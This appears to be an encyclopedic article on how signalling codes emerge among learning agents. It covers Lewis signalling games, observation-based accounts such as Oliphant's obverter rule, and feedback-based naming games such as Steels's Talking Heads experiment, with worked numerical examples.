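# Emergent communication among reinforcement-learning agents that must coordinate parallel and serial tasks

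## What a signal is and why the first one is hard to get

Emergent communication is the study of how agents that start with no shared code come to use signals that their partners understand. The agents may be animals, people or robots, and since about 2016 many have been computer programs that learn by trial and error. Biologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists study the subject and disagree about what causes such a code to arise.

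Suppose two agents must lift a table together. Each holds one end, and neither can see the other's hands. If one lifts alone, the table tips. This is a parallel task, which succeeds only if two or more agents act at the same time. If one agent must instead wipe the table before the other sets plates on it, the task is serial. Different agents must do its steps in order, so one must know when the other has finished. In both kinds of task, an agent needs information that only its partner has.

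In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) built both demands into a grid world. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the cells next to it. In one game, they must pick up the more valuable of two items at the same moment, though each has seen the value of only one. In the other, they must pick up two items in the order the items appeared, acting together on each one, so the game combines the parallel and serial demands. The researchers made the agents invisible to each other so that neither could simply watch where its partner was going.

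An agent can coordinate with its partner by watching it, without being told anything. Suppose two agents must lift a table together, and one end tilts a little whenever the agent at the other end takes the weight. The partner can use the tilt to time its own lift, even though the first agent didn't lift in order to inform it. The tilt is a cue, something an agent does or leaves behind for other reasons, from which another agent can learn something useful. Now suppose the agent grunts just before it lifts, and does so because its earlier grunts led the partner to lift too. This grunt is a signal, an act or mark that one agent produces because of the effect it has on another agent that responds to it. If the agent grunted only from effort, the same sound would be a cue.

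Biologists draw the line in much the same place. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) defines a signal as an act that affects the behaviour of others, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response evolved too. Only the response evolved in the case of a cue, and only the act evolved in the case of coercion, such as a shove, since the one who gets shoved needs no adaptation in order to move. Smit's example of a cue that became a signal is a dog's bared teeth, which at first merely came before a bite and later became a threat in their own right. For agents that learn, "evolved" becomes "learned", and the test is still whether the act became common because of its effect on the partner, which cannot be determined from a single recording of a grunt and a lift.

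The definition makes the first signal hard to get. Grunting has no benefit until somebody responds to grunts, and attending to grunts has no benefit until somebody grunts for a reason. *How do communication systems emerge?* (Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, 2012) calls this starting problem a "chicken-and-egg problem". Its mathematical model of evolution shows that a population in which nobody signals and nobody responds is stable, even when both sides would gain from communicating.

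### The smallest game with a code in it

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game that makes the difficulty precise. In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees the situation, a receiver sees only the signal and acts, and both earn a reward if the act fits the situation. The two agents in the table example play such a game once they have lifted the table. The agent walking forwards can see whether the door is to the left or to the right, and each is equally likely. The agent walking backwards cannot see the door, but it can hear its partner, which can make a high call or a low one. If the agent walking backwards steps towards the door, both score 1; otherwise both score 0. Neither call has a meaning at the start.

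Each player has four fixed rules to choose from. The sender can make a different call for each door, in either of two ways, or always make one of the two calls. The receiver can step to a different side for each call, again in either of two ways, or always step to one of the two sides. The sixteen pairs of rules fall into five groups.

| Sender's rule | Receiver's rule | Number of pairs | Average score | Who could score more by changing alone |
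|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call follows the door | Step follows the call, the right way round | 2 | 1 | Nobody |
| Call follows the door | Step follows the call, the wrong way round | 2 | 0 | Either |
| Call follows the door | Always the same step | 4 | 1/2 | The receiver |
| Always the same call | Step follows the call | 4 | 1/2 | The sender |
| Always the same call | Always the same step | 4 | 1/2 | Nobody |

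The two pairs that score 1 are the signalling systems, in which each situation gets its own signal and each signal gets the right response. One uses the high call for a door on the left, the other uses the low call, and they work equally well.

Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses the same two-by-two game and measures how much information a signal carries about a situation. The amount, in bits, is log₂ of P(situation | signal) / P(situation), the factor by which the signal changes the situation's probability. In a signalling system, the call raises the probability of "left" from 1/2 to 1, so it carries log₂ 2, or one bit, exactly enough to distinguish the two situations. In the bottom row of the table, the sender is pooling, which means it uses one signal for several situations. The call then carries zero bits, so the receiver can only guess and is right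 half the time.

The bottom row shows the starting problem. Both players would prefer the top row, but neither can raise the score alone. Varying the call doesn't help while the receiver always steps the same way, and responding to the call doesn't help while the sender always makes the same one. The third and fourth rows score no better, but in each of them one half of a code already exists, and the other player can complete it without help. We therefore need to explain how either half arises before the other.

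Random behaviour on both sides is much like the bottom row, since every response to a random call scores 1/2 on average. It is easier to escape, because chance can move the agents out of it. In this smallest game, simple reward learning eventually reaches a signalling system. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) credits this result to Argiento and colleagues.

Agents have more ways to get stuck in larger games. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) gives a case with three situations, three signals and three acts. The sender has a working signal for the third situation but uses signal A for both the first and the second, and the receiver always answers A with act 1. If the three situations are equally likely, the pair scores 2/3. Using the spare signal B for the second situation could raise the score to 1, but the sender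 has no reason to use B as long as the receiver does not answer it with act 2. A pair that already communicates can therefore face the starting problem again with each new signal.

Lewis's game is also easier than most real situations because it provides calls that have no other use and a receiver with nothing else to go by. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* removes both. Its agents search a grid for food and carry a light. Evolution can set how much they move, whether they switch on the light when they stand on food, and whether they move towards lights. Communication did not emerge when all of these started at zero. It could emerge when either the lighting up or the approach to lights was in place from the start, much as the third and fourth rows of the table would suggest. People in comparable experiments manage without such a head start, apparently because they can make it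 plain that they are trying to communicate.

Those simulated agents evolve, but *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) describes the same difficulty for agents that learn. It describes them as stuck in non-communicative local optima, which are states without communication that no small change in behaviour improves.

### What the learner receives

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial, where acts followed by reward become more likely. The learner has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each act for each thing it may observe. It acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts the policy. Its aim is to maximise the expected value of R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, the sum of its rewards over time, with later ones discounted by a factor γ (notation from Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*). The learner has to explore,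 because if it always did what looked best so far, it would never come across anything better. The agents of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues explore by drawing both their moves and their messages at random, with the probabilities their policy gives. Both agents get the same reward, even if only one of them made a mistake. Sharing the reward removes any motive to deceive, but it doesn't show which agent's act earned it.

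A first signal is harder to get when the partner is also learning. For each agent, the partner is a part of the environment that keeps changing. Suppose two agents must lift a table together, and one of them lifts on one try in five. The other's lifts then succeed a fifth of the time. If the first agent lifts less often after many failures, the other's lifts also succeed less often, although the table has not changed. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, point out that every adjustment by one agent changes the rules of the game for the others, so the process looks more like coevolution than like one agent solving a fixed problem.

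Engineers often reduce the difficulty with centralised training, in which agents share information or gradients (the corrections that a learning program applies to its network) during training, but each later acts on its own observations. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues deliberately avoided this, giving each agent its own network and only its own experience to learn from. This matters for any claim about how codes start, because a sender that gets corrections passed back through the receiver's network gets information about how a different message would have changed the response. That is much more information than a reward provides.

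Reward is one of three things an agent may be able to learn signals from. Suppose a corridor has ten doors, and the agent's partner calls out "bim" to mean door four.

In observational learning, the learner observes which signals others use for which meanings and receives no reward or correction. For example, it sees its partner look at door four and hears "bim". This shows it the pairing directly, but it never finds out whether anybody understood. *Learning and the Emergence of Coordinated Communication* (1997) studies populations whose new members learn this way.

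In feedback learning, the learner takes part in the exchange, and then someone tells or shows it whether the signal was understood and what it meant. For example, it hears "bim", goes to door seven, and sees its partner point to door four. A learner that has only reward goes to door seven, earns nothing, and still has nine doors to choose from. It has little to learn from until it guesses correctly by luck.

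Spike and colleagues describe the difference in terms of referential information, that is, information about which meaning goes with which signal. Classic signalling games don't provide it, since only the success of the act counts. The distinction is not always clear in practice, and some models are labelled both "reinforcement" and "feedback". *Investigating social interaction strategies for bootstrapping lexicon development* (Vogt and Coumans, 2003) compares three games that differ mainly in this respect. In the first, the hearer's attention is on the right object from the start. In the second, the hearer receives a correction afterwards. In the third, the hearer gets neither kind of help and has to link the word with every meaning in view until a pattern emerges. The first two games were better at building a vocabulary from nothing, though the third could also develop one under some conditions.

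More information does not necessarily solve the problem of getting a first signal, because pointing at door four already communicates "door four". *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) raises this objection to accounts that rely on feedback: if the agents can already convey what they meant, a new signal only duplicates what they have. The objection is strongest against a claim to explain the very first signal, and much weaker against a claim to explain how agents that can point come to have words.

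### Exchanging labels and acting in a world

Lowe and colleagues divide the question of whether agents communicate into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages vary with what it knows or intends. It shows positive listening if its actions vary with the messages it receives, so that replacing a message with a blank one, with everything else the same, changes its behaviour. The terms are still in use. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three agents look for prey on a ten-by-ten grid. One finds it at step 9 and broadcasts a message. At step 10 another agent, which is blind by design, turns round and heads for the prey.

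Lowe and colleagues found that trained agents can send informative messages even when no other agent responds, though they would seem to have no reason to. In simple games where a table of payoffs sets the reward for each pair of actions, a sender's messages revealed its next action but had no effect on the other agent. This pattern was a by-product of the task and of how the researchers had built the network. Under the definitions above, such messages are at most cues that the other agent did not use.

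Listening can be just as easy to miss. Suppose two agents play a game whose payoffs change every round. One always announces its action truthfully, and the other always chooses the best reply. The best reply to the same announcement changes with the payoffs, so a simple average over rounds shows no link between message and reply, even though the listener uses every message.

How well success alone can replace such tests depends on what else the agents can do. In most simulations of the 1990s, agents only exchanged labels. *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (Wagner, Reggia and colleagues, 2003) reviewed sixty simulations and counted thirty-nine of this kind. Typically, one agent encodes an arbitrary meaning as a signal, a second agent decodes it, and the program checks whether the two meanings match. The other twenty-one simulations placed "situated" agents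 in a world with a task of their own, such as finding food or avoiding predators. One of these resembled the table-lifting case, because an agent could eat only if another agent was in the same cell.

Few of the situated agents learned during their lifetimes. In the largest group, seventeen studies with simple one-piece signals, only three used learning, and nearly all the rest used simulated evolution. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent language*, date the shift to multi-agent reinforcement learning to between 2016 and 2018.

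Agents that can only exchange labels can score only by communicating, so a high score is good evidence that they have a shared code. Agents that act in a simulated world may find another way to complete the task. This happened in two of the simulations that Wagner and colleagues reviewed, and signalling never appeared. Such a world is a harder test of any account of how signals begin, and it also contains cues, such as tilting tables, that label-exchanging agents never encounter.

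Researchers have given four main explanations of how a code starts. Some hold that observation is enough, because agents that copy the signals others use for particular meanings turn chance habits into a common code. Others, who work with naming games, attribute it to correction, because agents that find out after each exchange what was meant can keep the words that worked and drop competing ones. A third group holds that reward on a shared task is enough, because any chance match between signal and response earns both agents a reward and so becomes more likely. A fourth group, mostly students of animal behaviour, agrees with Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, that signals grow out of existing behaviour, such as a movement from which others could learn something useful before anyone made it to inform them.

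## The view that signals come from observing one another

Some researchers hold that a group can develop a shared code by watching how its members signal, without rewards, corrections or a teacher who already knows the code. At first everyone signals at random, but by chance some signals go with one meaning slightly more often than with another. If each learner copies the pairings it sees and slightly favors the more common ones, these small differences grow until everyone uses the same signal for the same meaning.

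Edwin Hutchins and Brian Hazlehurst, in *Auto-Organisation and Emergence of Shared Language Structure* (2002), call the process "modulated positive feedback". Feedback here means only that an effect strengthens its own cause, and agents do not find out whether they were understood. Once one agent has a signal, others are likely to pick it up, which makes it even more likely to spread. The modulation is a filter that lets some pairings of signal and meaning grow and others die out. In one family of simulations they describe, a speaker with no word for a meaning picks one at random from a very large set, and the listener, which already knows the meaning, records the pair. Each meaning soon has many words. If speakers then prefer the word they have met most often, the rarer words drop out, and each meaning ends up with one.

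Those simulations use a set of possible words so large that two meanings almost never share a word. A fuller account would also explain how the words come to differ from one another.

### Words for the phases of the moon

Hutchins and Hazlehurst had attempted this in 1995, in a simulation that starts with no words. Each agent is a small neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward through adjustable connections. Thirty-six input units take in a scene, a six-by-six picture of the moon in one of twelve phases. The numbers then pass through two layers of four units each to thirty-six output units, where the network has to reproduce the picture. Hutchins and Hazlehurst treated the second of these four-unit layers as the agent's voice, so the four numbers it produces for a scene are the agent's word for that scene.

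In each interaction, the program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a listener, and shows both of them the same scene. The speaker produces its word. The listener works out what its own word would have been and adjusts its connections to bring that word closer to the speaker's. It also adjusts them to bring its output closer to the picture. Both adjustments use backpropagation, a method that traces an error back through the network and corrects each connection according to its share in the error. If s is the scene, w an agent's word and o its output, a listener B that has just heard a speaker A is in effect reducing the sum of two errors:

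‖w_B(s) − w_A(s)‖² + ‖o_B(s) − s‖²

The first term makes agents share words, and the second keeps those words distinct. Both are necessary. At the start, every agent produces roughly the same word for every scene, so the agents agree almost perfectly but tell each other nothing, which is the most extreme form of pooling. If they only copied one another, they would have no reason to leave that state, because the first term is already close to zero.

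When the network has to reproduce the picture, each correction pushes the words for different scenes apart. The output layer receives information about the scene only through the four numbers of the word, so two scenes with the same word produce the same output, which cannot be right for both. Suppose one scene consisted of thirty-six dark cells, coded 0, and another of thirty-six lit cells, coded 1. With one word for both, the network could do no better than output ½ everywhere, leaving a squared error of ¼ in each cell, or 9 for each scene. With two different words, it could reduce the error to zero.

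Reproducing the picture alone would not be enough either, because each agent could settle on twelve private words. Early in a run, the two demands often pull the same connection in opposite directions. Once two agents partly agree on a word, the demands begin to reinforce each other, and the agreement spreads as other agents meet a more consistent set of speakers.

Wagner and colleagues describe two experiments. The first used only a handful of agents (six according to their review, four according to Hutchins and Hazlehurst's later account). Each scene came to have its own word, shared by the whole population, and the agents could pass the system on to others. Although the agents used the same words, the connections inside their networks still differed.

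The second experiment used simpler networks and thousands of interactions, and compared populations of five and fifteen agents. The larger population was much slower to agree. It starts with more variety and has 210 possible speaker-listener pairs, compared with 20 in the smaller one. Some of the slowdown may come from less exposure, since each agent in the larger population listens only a third as often over the same number of interactions.

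Other simulations of learning agents also found that larger populations take longer to agree. But when agents inherit their codes, larger populations can converge faster, as in a 1995 simulation by Levin that Wagner and colleagues review. A large population is more likely to contain a few agents whose codes already partly match, and those agents leave more offspring. Learning agents instead have to eliminate the differences among their codes. If codes do start through observation, they should therefore start most easily in small groups.

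The moon simulation is good evidence that a shared and distinct vocabulary can arise without any reward for communicating. Wagner and colleagues object that supervised learning, which gives a learner the correct answer, is an unrealistic assumption. The objection has less force here than usual, because the listener perceives both of its targets itself when it hears the speaker's word and sees the picture. A more serious limit is that speaker and listener always see the same scene, so the listener never needs the word to learn anything about it. The words are also not fully arbitrary. Because four numbers have to summarise a picture, parts of each word encode features of the scene, which Hutchins and Hazlehurst count as a weakness in a model of human vocabulary.

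### Why a sender should bother

Michael Oliphant, who also worked at UC San Diego, first studied how communication evolves and later how it is learned. In *The Dilemma of Saussurean Communication*, Oliphant (1996) asked who has to benefit before a code can evolve. A Saussurean system, named after the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, is a signalling system shared by a whole population, in which everyone can both send and receive.

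Oliphant ran four simulations with a genetic algorithm, a program that copies the more successful agents into the next generation with small random changes. When selection favoured both good senders and good receivers, a shared code evolved. When it favoured only good receivers, no code evolved. The second case is more realistic, since a monkey that hears a leopard alarm gains by climbing a tree, while the benefit to the caller is less obvious. If sending well brings no advantage, the senders' habits can drift, leaving the receivers with nothing reliable to respond to.

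The other two simulations still selected agents only for how well they received signals, but changed who met whom. In one, agents interacted repeatedly with the same partner and could base their behaviour on what had happened before. In the other, agents were arranged in space, where relatives tend to be close together, so a good sender mostly helped its own kin. Codes evolved in both. Oliphant took the two methods from research on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both would do better by cooperating.

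These results also apply to learners, which can build a code with others only if they are disposed to make themselves understood. The simulations show when evolution would favour that disposition. Agents that always share one reward, like those of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, are in the same easy position as the agents in Oliphant's first simulation.

### Sending what others will understand

Oliphant's 1997 dissertation, *Formal Approaches to Innate and Learned Communication*, argues that observation is the right model for how animals could learn a code, but that a learner should choose whatever behaviour communicates best with the population it observes instead of simply imitating that population. *Learning and the Emergence of Coordinated Communication*, which Oliphant wrote with Batali in the same year, gives a procedure for doing this and proves how well it works.

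Under this procedure, the obverter rule, the learner conveys a meaning by sending the signal that the population is most likely to interpret as that meaning. When it receives a signal, it chooses the meaning for which the population is most likely to have sent that signal. A copier instead sends the signals that others send and interprets signals as others do.

Suppose there are two equally common meanings, 1 and 2, and two signals, A and B. The population has only slight habits.

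| Case | Population, and anyone who copies it | Obverter |
|---|---|---|
| Has meaning 1 to convey | A with probability 0.7, B with 0.3 | Always A |
| Has meaning 2 to convey | A with probability 0.6, B with 0.4 | Always B |
| Hears A | Meaning 1 with probability 0.6, meaning 2 with 0.4 | Always meaning 1 |
| Hears B | Either meaning with probability 0.5 | Always meaning 2 |

When two copiers communicate, meaning 1 gets across with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. Meaning 2 gets across with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44. The average is 0.505, hardly better than guessing.

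An obverter now joins the population. To express meaning 1, it sends A, because the others interpret A as meaning 1 with probability 0.6 and B as meaning 1 with probability 0.5. To express meaning 2, it sends B, because the others interpret B as meaning 2 with probability 0.5 and A as meaning 2 with probability 0.4. It does so even though the others send A for meaning 2 with probability 0.6. When it hears A, it chooses meaning 1, because the others send A with probability 0.7 for meaning 1 and 0.6 for meaning 2. When it hears B, it chooses meaning 2, because the others send B with probability 0.4 for meaning 2 and 0.3 for meaning 1.

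As a sender, the obverter gets meaning 1 across with probability 0.6 and meaning 2 with probability 0.5, an average of 0.55. As a receiver, it is right with probability 0.7 for meaning 1 and 0.4 for meaning 2, which also averages 0.55. No learner could do better with this population. A sender that mixed its signals for meaning 1 would succeed with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and the same reasoning covers the other three choices. Because the obverter's behaviour is unambiguous, two obverters that learned from this population always understand each other and score 1.

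A learner that exaggerated what it saw, always sending the population's most common signal for each meaning, would send A for both meanings, because A's frequencies of 0.7 and 0.6 are each more than a half. This would turn a weak code into complete pooling. The same filter works when speakers draw words from a very large set, but it fails when signals are scarce and two meanings have begun to share one.

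If new members keep arriving and learning by the obverter rule, the population's accuracy climbs. When one obverter replaces one member in a population of ten, accuracy rises from 0.505 to about 0.518, averaged over all pairings of sender and receiver, including each member paired with itself. The next newcomer observes slightly clearer habits and scores 0.595 with the population, compared with 0.55 for the first. When five of the ten are obverters, average accuracy is about 0.65, and when all ten are, it is 1. A newcomer does at least as well with the population as a typical member does, because the population's accuracy is an average over its members' habits, while the obverter takes the best available choice for every meaning and every signal. *Learning and the Emergence of Coordinated Communication* reports that if all new members learn in this way, or by one of the approximations that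 the paper describes, coordination steadily increases until the system is highly coordinated.

The proof assumes that learners know the population's probabilities exactly, but real learners see only a sample of what others do. Simulated populations still converged when each generation learned from samples. Oliphant's dissertation adds a Bayesian version, which weighs the evidence from a sample by the rules of probability. It could learn an existing code and could also build one from a population that began by signalling at random. Observation may therefore explain how codes start as well as how they spread, though critics dispute whether a population that already sends and interprets signals at random is a true starting point.

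The previous example was easy because the population's sending and interpreting leaned the same way. If the sending habits stay the same but the population interprets A as meaning 1 with probability only 0.4, an obverter sends B for meaning 1 and A for meaning 2, because others are likelier to interpret those signals correctly. It still interprets A as meaning 1, because others still send A for meaning 1 more often. It scores 0.55 with the population, as before, but two such obverters misunderstand each other every time. Replacing one member in ten with an obverter still raises the population's average accuracy, from 0.495 to just under 0.5, but replacing everyone at once would lower it to zero. The rule guarantees that a learner does as well as possible with the population it observes, but not that it does well with other learners of its own age.

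### Learning by association

Comparing probabilities sounds demanding for an animal. In *The learning barrier*, Oliphant (1999) therefore looked for the simplest mechanism that could learn a signalling code, and tested Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between things that occur together. His network associated signals with the meanings it observed them used for, and could both establish a simple code and maintain one.

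The version that worked included lateral inhibition, a form of competition between links. The population from the first example shows why this matters. Suppose a learner watches a hundred uses of each meaning. It sees A seventy times and B thirty times with meaning 1, and A sixty times and B forty times with meaning 2. If it only strengthened links and sent along the strongest one, it would use A for both meanings. Competition makes the link between B and meaning 2 count for more when B seldom goes with anything else. In effect, the learner considers what share of a signal's uses belongs to a meaning. Meaning 2 accounts for 57 per cent of the 70 uses of B, but only 46 per cent of the 130 uses of A. A learner that goes by these shares sends B for meaning 2 and A for meaning 1, as the obverter does.

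Such a learner needs to observe only what others send, not how they interpret it. It uses a single set of links for both sending and interpreting, so the two cannot contradict each other. In the population where obverters misunderstood one another, learners of this kind would score only 0.5 with their elders but 1 with each other. Wagner and colleagues report a similar advantage in an early simulation by Hurford (1989), where learners that derived both sending and interpreting from one side of others' behaviour communicated better than learners that copied each side separately.

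The result depends on the learning rule being biased towards unambiguous codes. Oliphant thought a suitable form of Hebbian learning was well within the abilities of most animals, but *The Importance of Rapid Cultural Convergence* argues that this bias may not be so common. In its model, natural selection acts on the genes for learning rules, while cultural transmission favours whichever codes suit the rules already present. The bias then has to evolve, so a theory of how codes start should also explain the bias.

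### Observation instead of reward

Smith (2001) reports Oliphant's objection to the idea that individuals learn signals from reward, even though an agent that communicates well usually gains by it. The objection is about the time that learning by failure takes. Error signals work well over evolutionary time, because a lineage can lose many individuals and still improve, but within a single life one failure may be fatal. A young monkey that learned alarm calls by trial would have to try the wrong response to the leopard call, perhaps more than once. If it instead watches its elders climb when they hear the call, it can learn the response without taking that risk.

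The argument is strong for animals whose signals concern danger. It is weaker for signals about food or play, where a mistake does little harm, and weaker still for simulated agents, which can fail many thousands of times and start again. Learning from feedback avoids some of the danger, but Blythe and Fisch object that it needs a partner that can already convey the meaning.

Learning by observation also requires access to the signal's meaning, which Oliphant regarded as its central difficulty. A learner can hear a signal without knowing what it is about. If an agent looks at door four and calls "bim", the word might mean the door, its number or an instruction to open it. Smith traces the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine, and notes that models avoid it if they give the listener the meaning along with the signal. The learners in the worked example avoid it too, because they could always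 tell whether A was being used for meaning 1 or meaning 2.

Oliphant concluded in *The learning barrier* that the demands of learning are unlikely to explain why learned codes are so rare among animals, since even simple association is enough once the meanings are visible. The more probable explanation is the difficulty of working out what a signaller intends to convey. Oliphant's companion paper, *Rethinking the language bottleneck* (1998), argues that human language is the only existing system of learned arbitrary reference, in which words refer to things by convention and each generation has to learn the conventions. Working out the meaning is hardest in such a system because an arbitrary signal does not resemble what it stands for. On this account, people differ from other animals in being able to learn such a code at all, even apart from grammar.

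Hazlehurst and Hutchins made observation less automatic in a 1998 successor to the moon simulation. Speaker and listener now see several objects on a grid, and the speaker has one in mind. Each agent can see where the other is looking. Early in a run they attend to the same object only by chance, and when they do, they can align their words for it. Over time they learn to follow each other's gaze, and they develop words for objects and for shifts of attention, such as a move to the left. An agent that had to find its way to a target alone did not develop such a language.

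Gaze narrows down what a word could be about, but the simulated agents can perceive it only because they were designed with a channel for it, separate from their channel for words. Hutchins and Johnson (2009), in *Modeling the Emergence of Language as an Embodied Collective Cognitive Activity*, point out that this design determines in advance which events are signals. An animal sees and hears signals mixed in with everything else that others do, so it has to pick out a signal before it can work out what the signal means.

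## The view that signals come from feedback in naming games

In the 1990s, Luc Steels built simulated agents that find out whether they were understood each time they use a word. Agents that learn only by observation get no such feedback. Steels took the idea of a "language game" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in some shared activity. In the simulations, a language game is a short exchange between two agents, with fixed rules and a clear outcome. The agents start with no words, play thousands of games in changing pairs, and end up with a shared vocabulary.

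### Two games and one scoring rule

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes two such games. In the naming game, a program draws a speaker and a hearer at random from the population. The speaker picks a meaning, such as "dark", from a list that all the agents share, and sends its word for it. If it has no word, it can invent one from random syllables. The hearer looks up the word in its own vocabulary and replies with the meaning it finds. The game succeeds if the two meanings match. If they don't, or if the hearer doesn't know the word, the speaker transmits the meaning itself, and the hearer can store the word with that meaning.

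The guessing game removes the shared list, so the agents have to develop meanings as well as words. Both agents see the same group of coloured shapes, and the speaker picks one and looks for a feature that distinguishes it from the others. Each agent can measure properties such as width, redness and horizontal position. It forms categories by splitting a measurement's range in half, and later splitting the halves, mostly when its existing categories fail to tell shapes apart. Among a red square, a blue triangle and a green circle, "red" is enough to identify the square. If there is also a red triangle, the speaker needs another feature or a combination of features.

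The speaker sends a word for the feature. The hearer looks for a shape that fits its own meaning for this word and points to it. If it points to the wrong shape, or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the right one. The hearer now knows which shape the speaker meant, but not which feature. It has to find a feature that would single out that shape and assume that the speaker meant the same one.

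In both games, an agent gives each pairing of a word with a meaning a score between 0 and 1 and prefers pairings with higher scores. After a successful game, both agents add 0.1 to the pairing they used. The speaker also takes 0.1 from every other word it has for that meaning, and the hearer takes 0.1 from every other meaning it has for that word. In Steels's example, an agent has four words for "dark", one of which, "pama", can also mean "large". If the speaker and hearer have the same scores and the speaker successfully uses "pama" for "dark", both add 0.1 to that pairing, the speaker takes 0.1 from its other three words for "dark", and the hearer takes 0.1 from the pairing of "pama" with "large".

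| Pairing | Both agents before | Speaker after | Hearer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| pama, "dark" | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| coba, "dark" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| zapo, "dark" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| bila, "dark" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| pama, "large" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The speaker's subtractions weaken synonyms, and the hearer's weaken pooling by pushing each word towards a single meaning. After a failed game, each agent only subtracts 0.1 from the score of the pairing it used. With the scores in the "before" column, the speaker would prefer "coba" only after failing with "pama" six times in a row.

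### How a population settles on one word

In a naming-game simulation with five agents and five meanings, the agents reached complete success after about 180 games. With twenty agents and twenty meanings, the success rate was above 95 per cent after about 5,000 games and reached 100 per cent after about 10,000. Each game involves two agents, so by the 5,000th game an agent had played about 500 times, or 25 times for each meaning.

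No agent in these runs knows what the others prefer, because its scores reflect only its own games. The scores still carry indirect information about the population, since a word that many agents know succeeds more often. An agent that succeeds with a word uses it more and teaches it to more hearers, who then succeed with it themselves, so a word's small lead tends to grow.

Steels traces one such case in a guessing-game simulation with ten agents. Agent 4 invented "notabefe" for "dark" in game 76. Twelve games later agent 7, which had never heard that word, invented "faluleru" for the same meaning and taught it to agent 4. Agent 4 soon scored "faluleru" higher than "notabefe" and passed it on to a third agent. Then "notabefe" came up in several games in a row and gained new users, and in game 140 another agent invented its own word. After 2,000 games "faluleru" had won. It was no better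 than the other words, but it had by chance come up slightly more often.

Agents can understand each other before they agree on what to say, much as a British speaker who says "pavement" understands an American who says "sidewalk". After 3,000 games in the run with twenty agents, an average of 83.5 per cent of the agents preferred the most popular word for a meaning, but only half did for "square". Failed games do little to remove the last differences, because games rarely fail once everyone knows the rarer words too. The differences shrink because the more common word comes up more often, and each success with it lowers the scores of its synonyms.

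An established vocabulary can also survive the loss of the agents that invented it. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one agent in a population of twenty every hundred games, and the others continued to communicate well. When they replaced one every ten games, the vocabulary collapsed because newcomers had too little time to learn it before they were replaced.

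### Robots that see different things

In 1999 Steels, Frédéric Kaplan and others moved the guessing game into the physical world in an experiment called the Talking Heads. Two cameras on motorised mounts faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes. Software agents took turns controlling the cameras, and an agent pointed at a shape by turning its camera towards it. Agents travelled between several sites over the internet.

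Over four months, the number of agents rose to just under 2,000, and they played 400,000 games. They created 8,000 words, of which about a hundred formed a stable core for concepts such as "left", "red" and "large". The smaller laboratory runs are better evidence of how a code starts, because in this run members of the public could log in and teach words to their agents.

Two cameras never record quite the same scene, so agents can give the same word different meanings. In one game, the speaker invented "bagaxe" to describe a rectangle as being very far to the left. The hearer's camera recorded the rectangle as somewhat wider, which made its size stand out most, so the hearer stored "bagaxe" as "large". In another game, both agents already used the same word for "green", but the speaker's software found two shapes on the board while the hearer's found three, two of them green. The game failed,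 and the hearer gave the word a second, wrong meaning.

Such mismatches can last a long time without doing any harm. In *Situated Grounded Word Semantics*, Steels and Kaplan describe a run in which twenty agents came close to complete success after about 1,000 games. Nearly all of them used the word "va" for one object, but some meant its low level of red, others a shade of blue, and others its height on the board. Each of these features picked out the right object, so the difference never showed up in a game. After 3,000 games, the experimenters moved the object close to another one, so its height no longer distinguished it. Success dropped, then quickly recovered as the agents that had relied on height learned a new meaning for "va".

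A change in the scenes agents see can even remove the most popular word. In a similar run, "xu" and "fepi" both meant a certain range of green, and nearly all the agents used "xu". Then the agents began to see two green objects together, and neither word could distinguish them. "Xu" led to further failures because it also had several other meanings in circulation, so the agents stopped using it and replaced it with "fepi", which had one clear meaning.

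Pointing in these games corrects the choice of object, so the agents have to agree on objects. They come to agree on meanings only as far as the environment distinguishes those meanings.

### What the design supplies

Steels and colleagues conclude that self-organisation, in which order arises from many local interactions without central control, is "perfectly adequate to explain language coherence". They also consider feedback indispensable, because agents that only count which words go with which meanings never test whether their pairings work, and so have no reason to arrive at a consistent code. This may be true of agents that simply copy, but Oliphant's learners only observed, and they reached a consistent code because the links in their memories competed. The claim about self-organisation is better supported, but it concerns how a population comes to agree, and the agents already have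 a good deal in common before they exchange any words.

The agents share the game from the start because Steels and colleagues programmed its script into each of them. The script specifies when to speak, when to point, what to do after a failure, and how to take turns as speaker and hearer. Steels and colleagues acknowledge that how agents could come to share a script without a programmer is an open problem, and they add that the same is true of physical cooperation on a shared task. Two agents that have to lift a table together do not start out knowing that they should respond to a grunt.

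The agents can also point, and understand pointing, from the start. Steels and colleagues tested how much depends on pointing in a simulation with twenty agents and ten meanings. No shared vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable, but one formed once the researchers made it accurate. When they made it unreliable again, the agents still communicated successfully, because the words were by then established enough to work without it. The same happened when the researchers garbled the words instead of the pointing. So feedback matters most at the beginning, which is also when the agents have no other way to convey what they mean. This supports the objection from Blythe and Fisch that feedback presupposes a partner that can already communicate.

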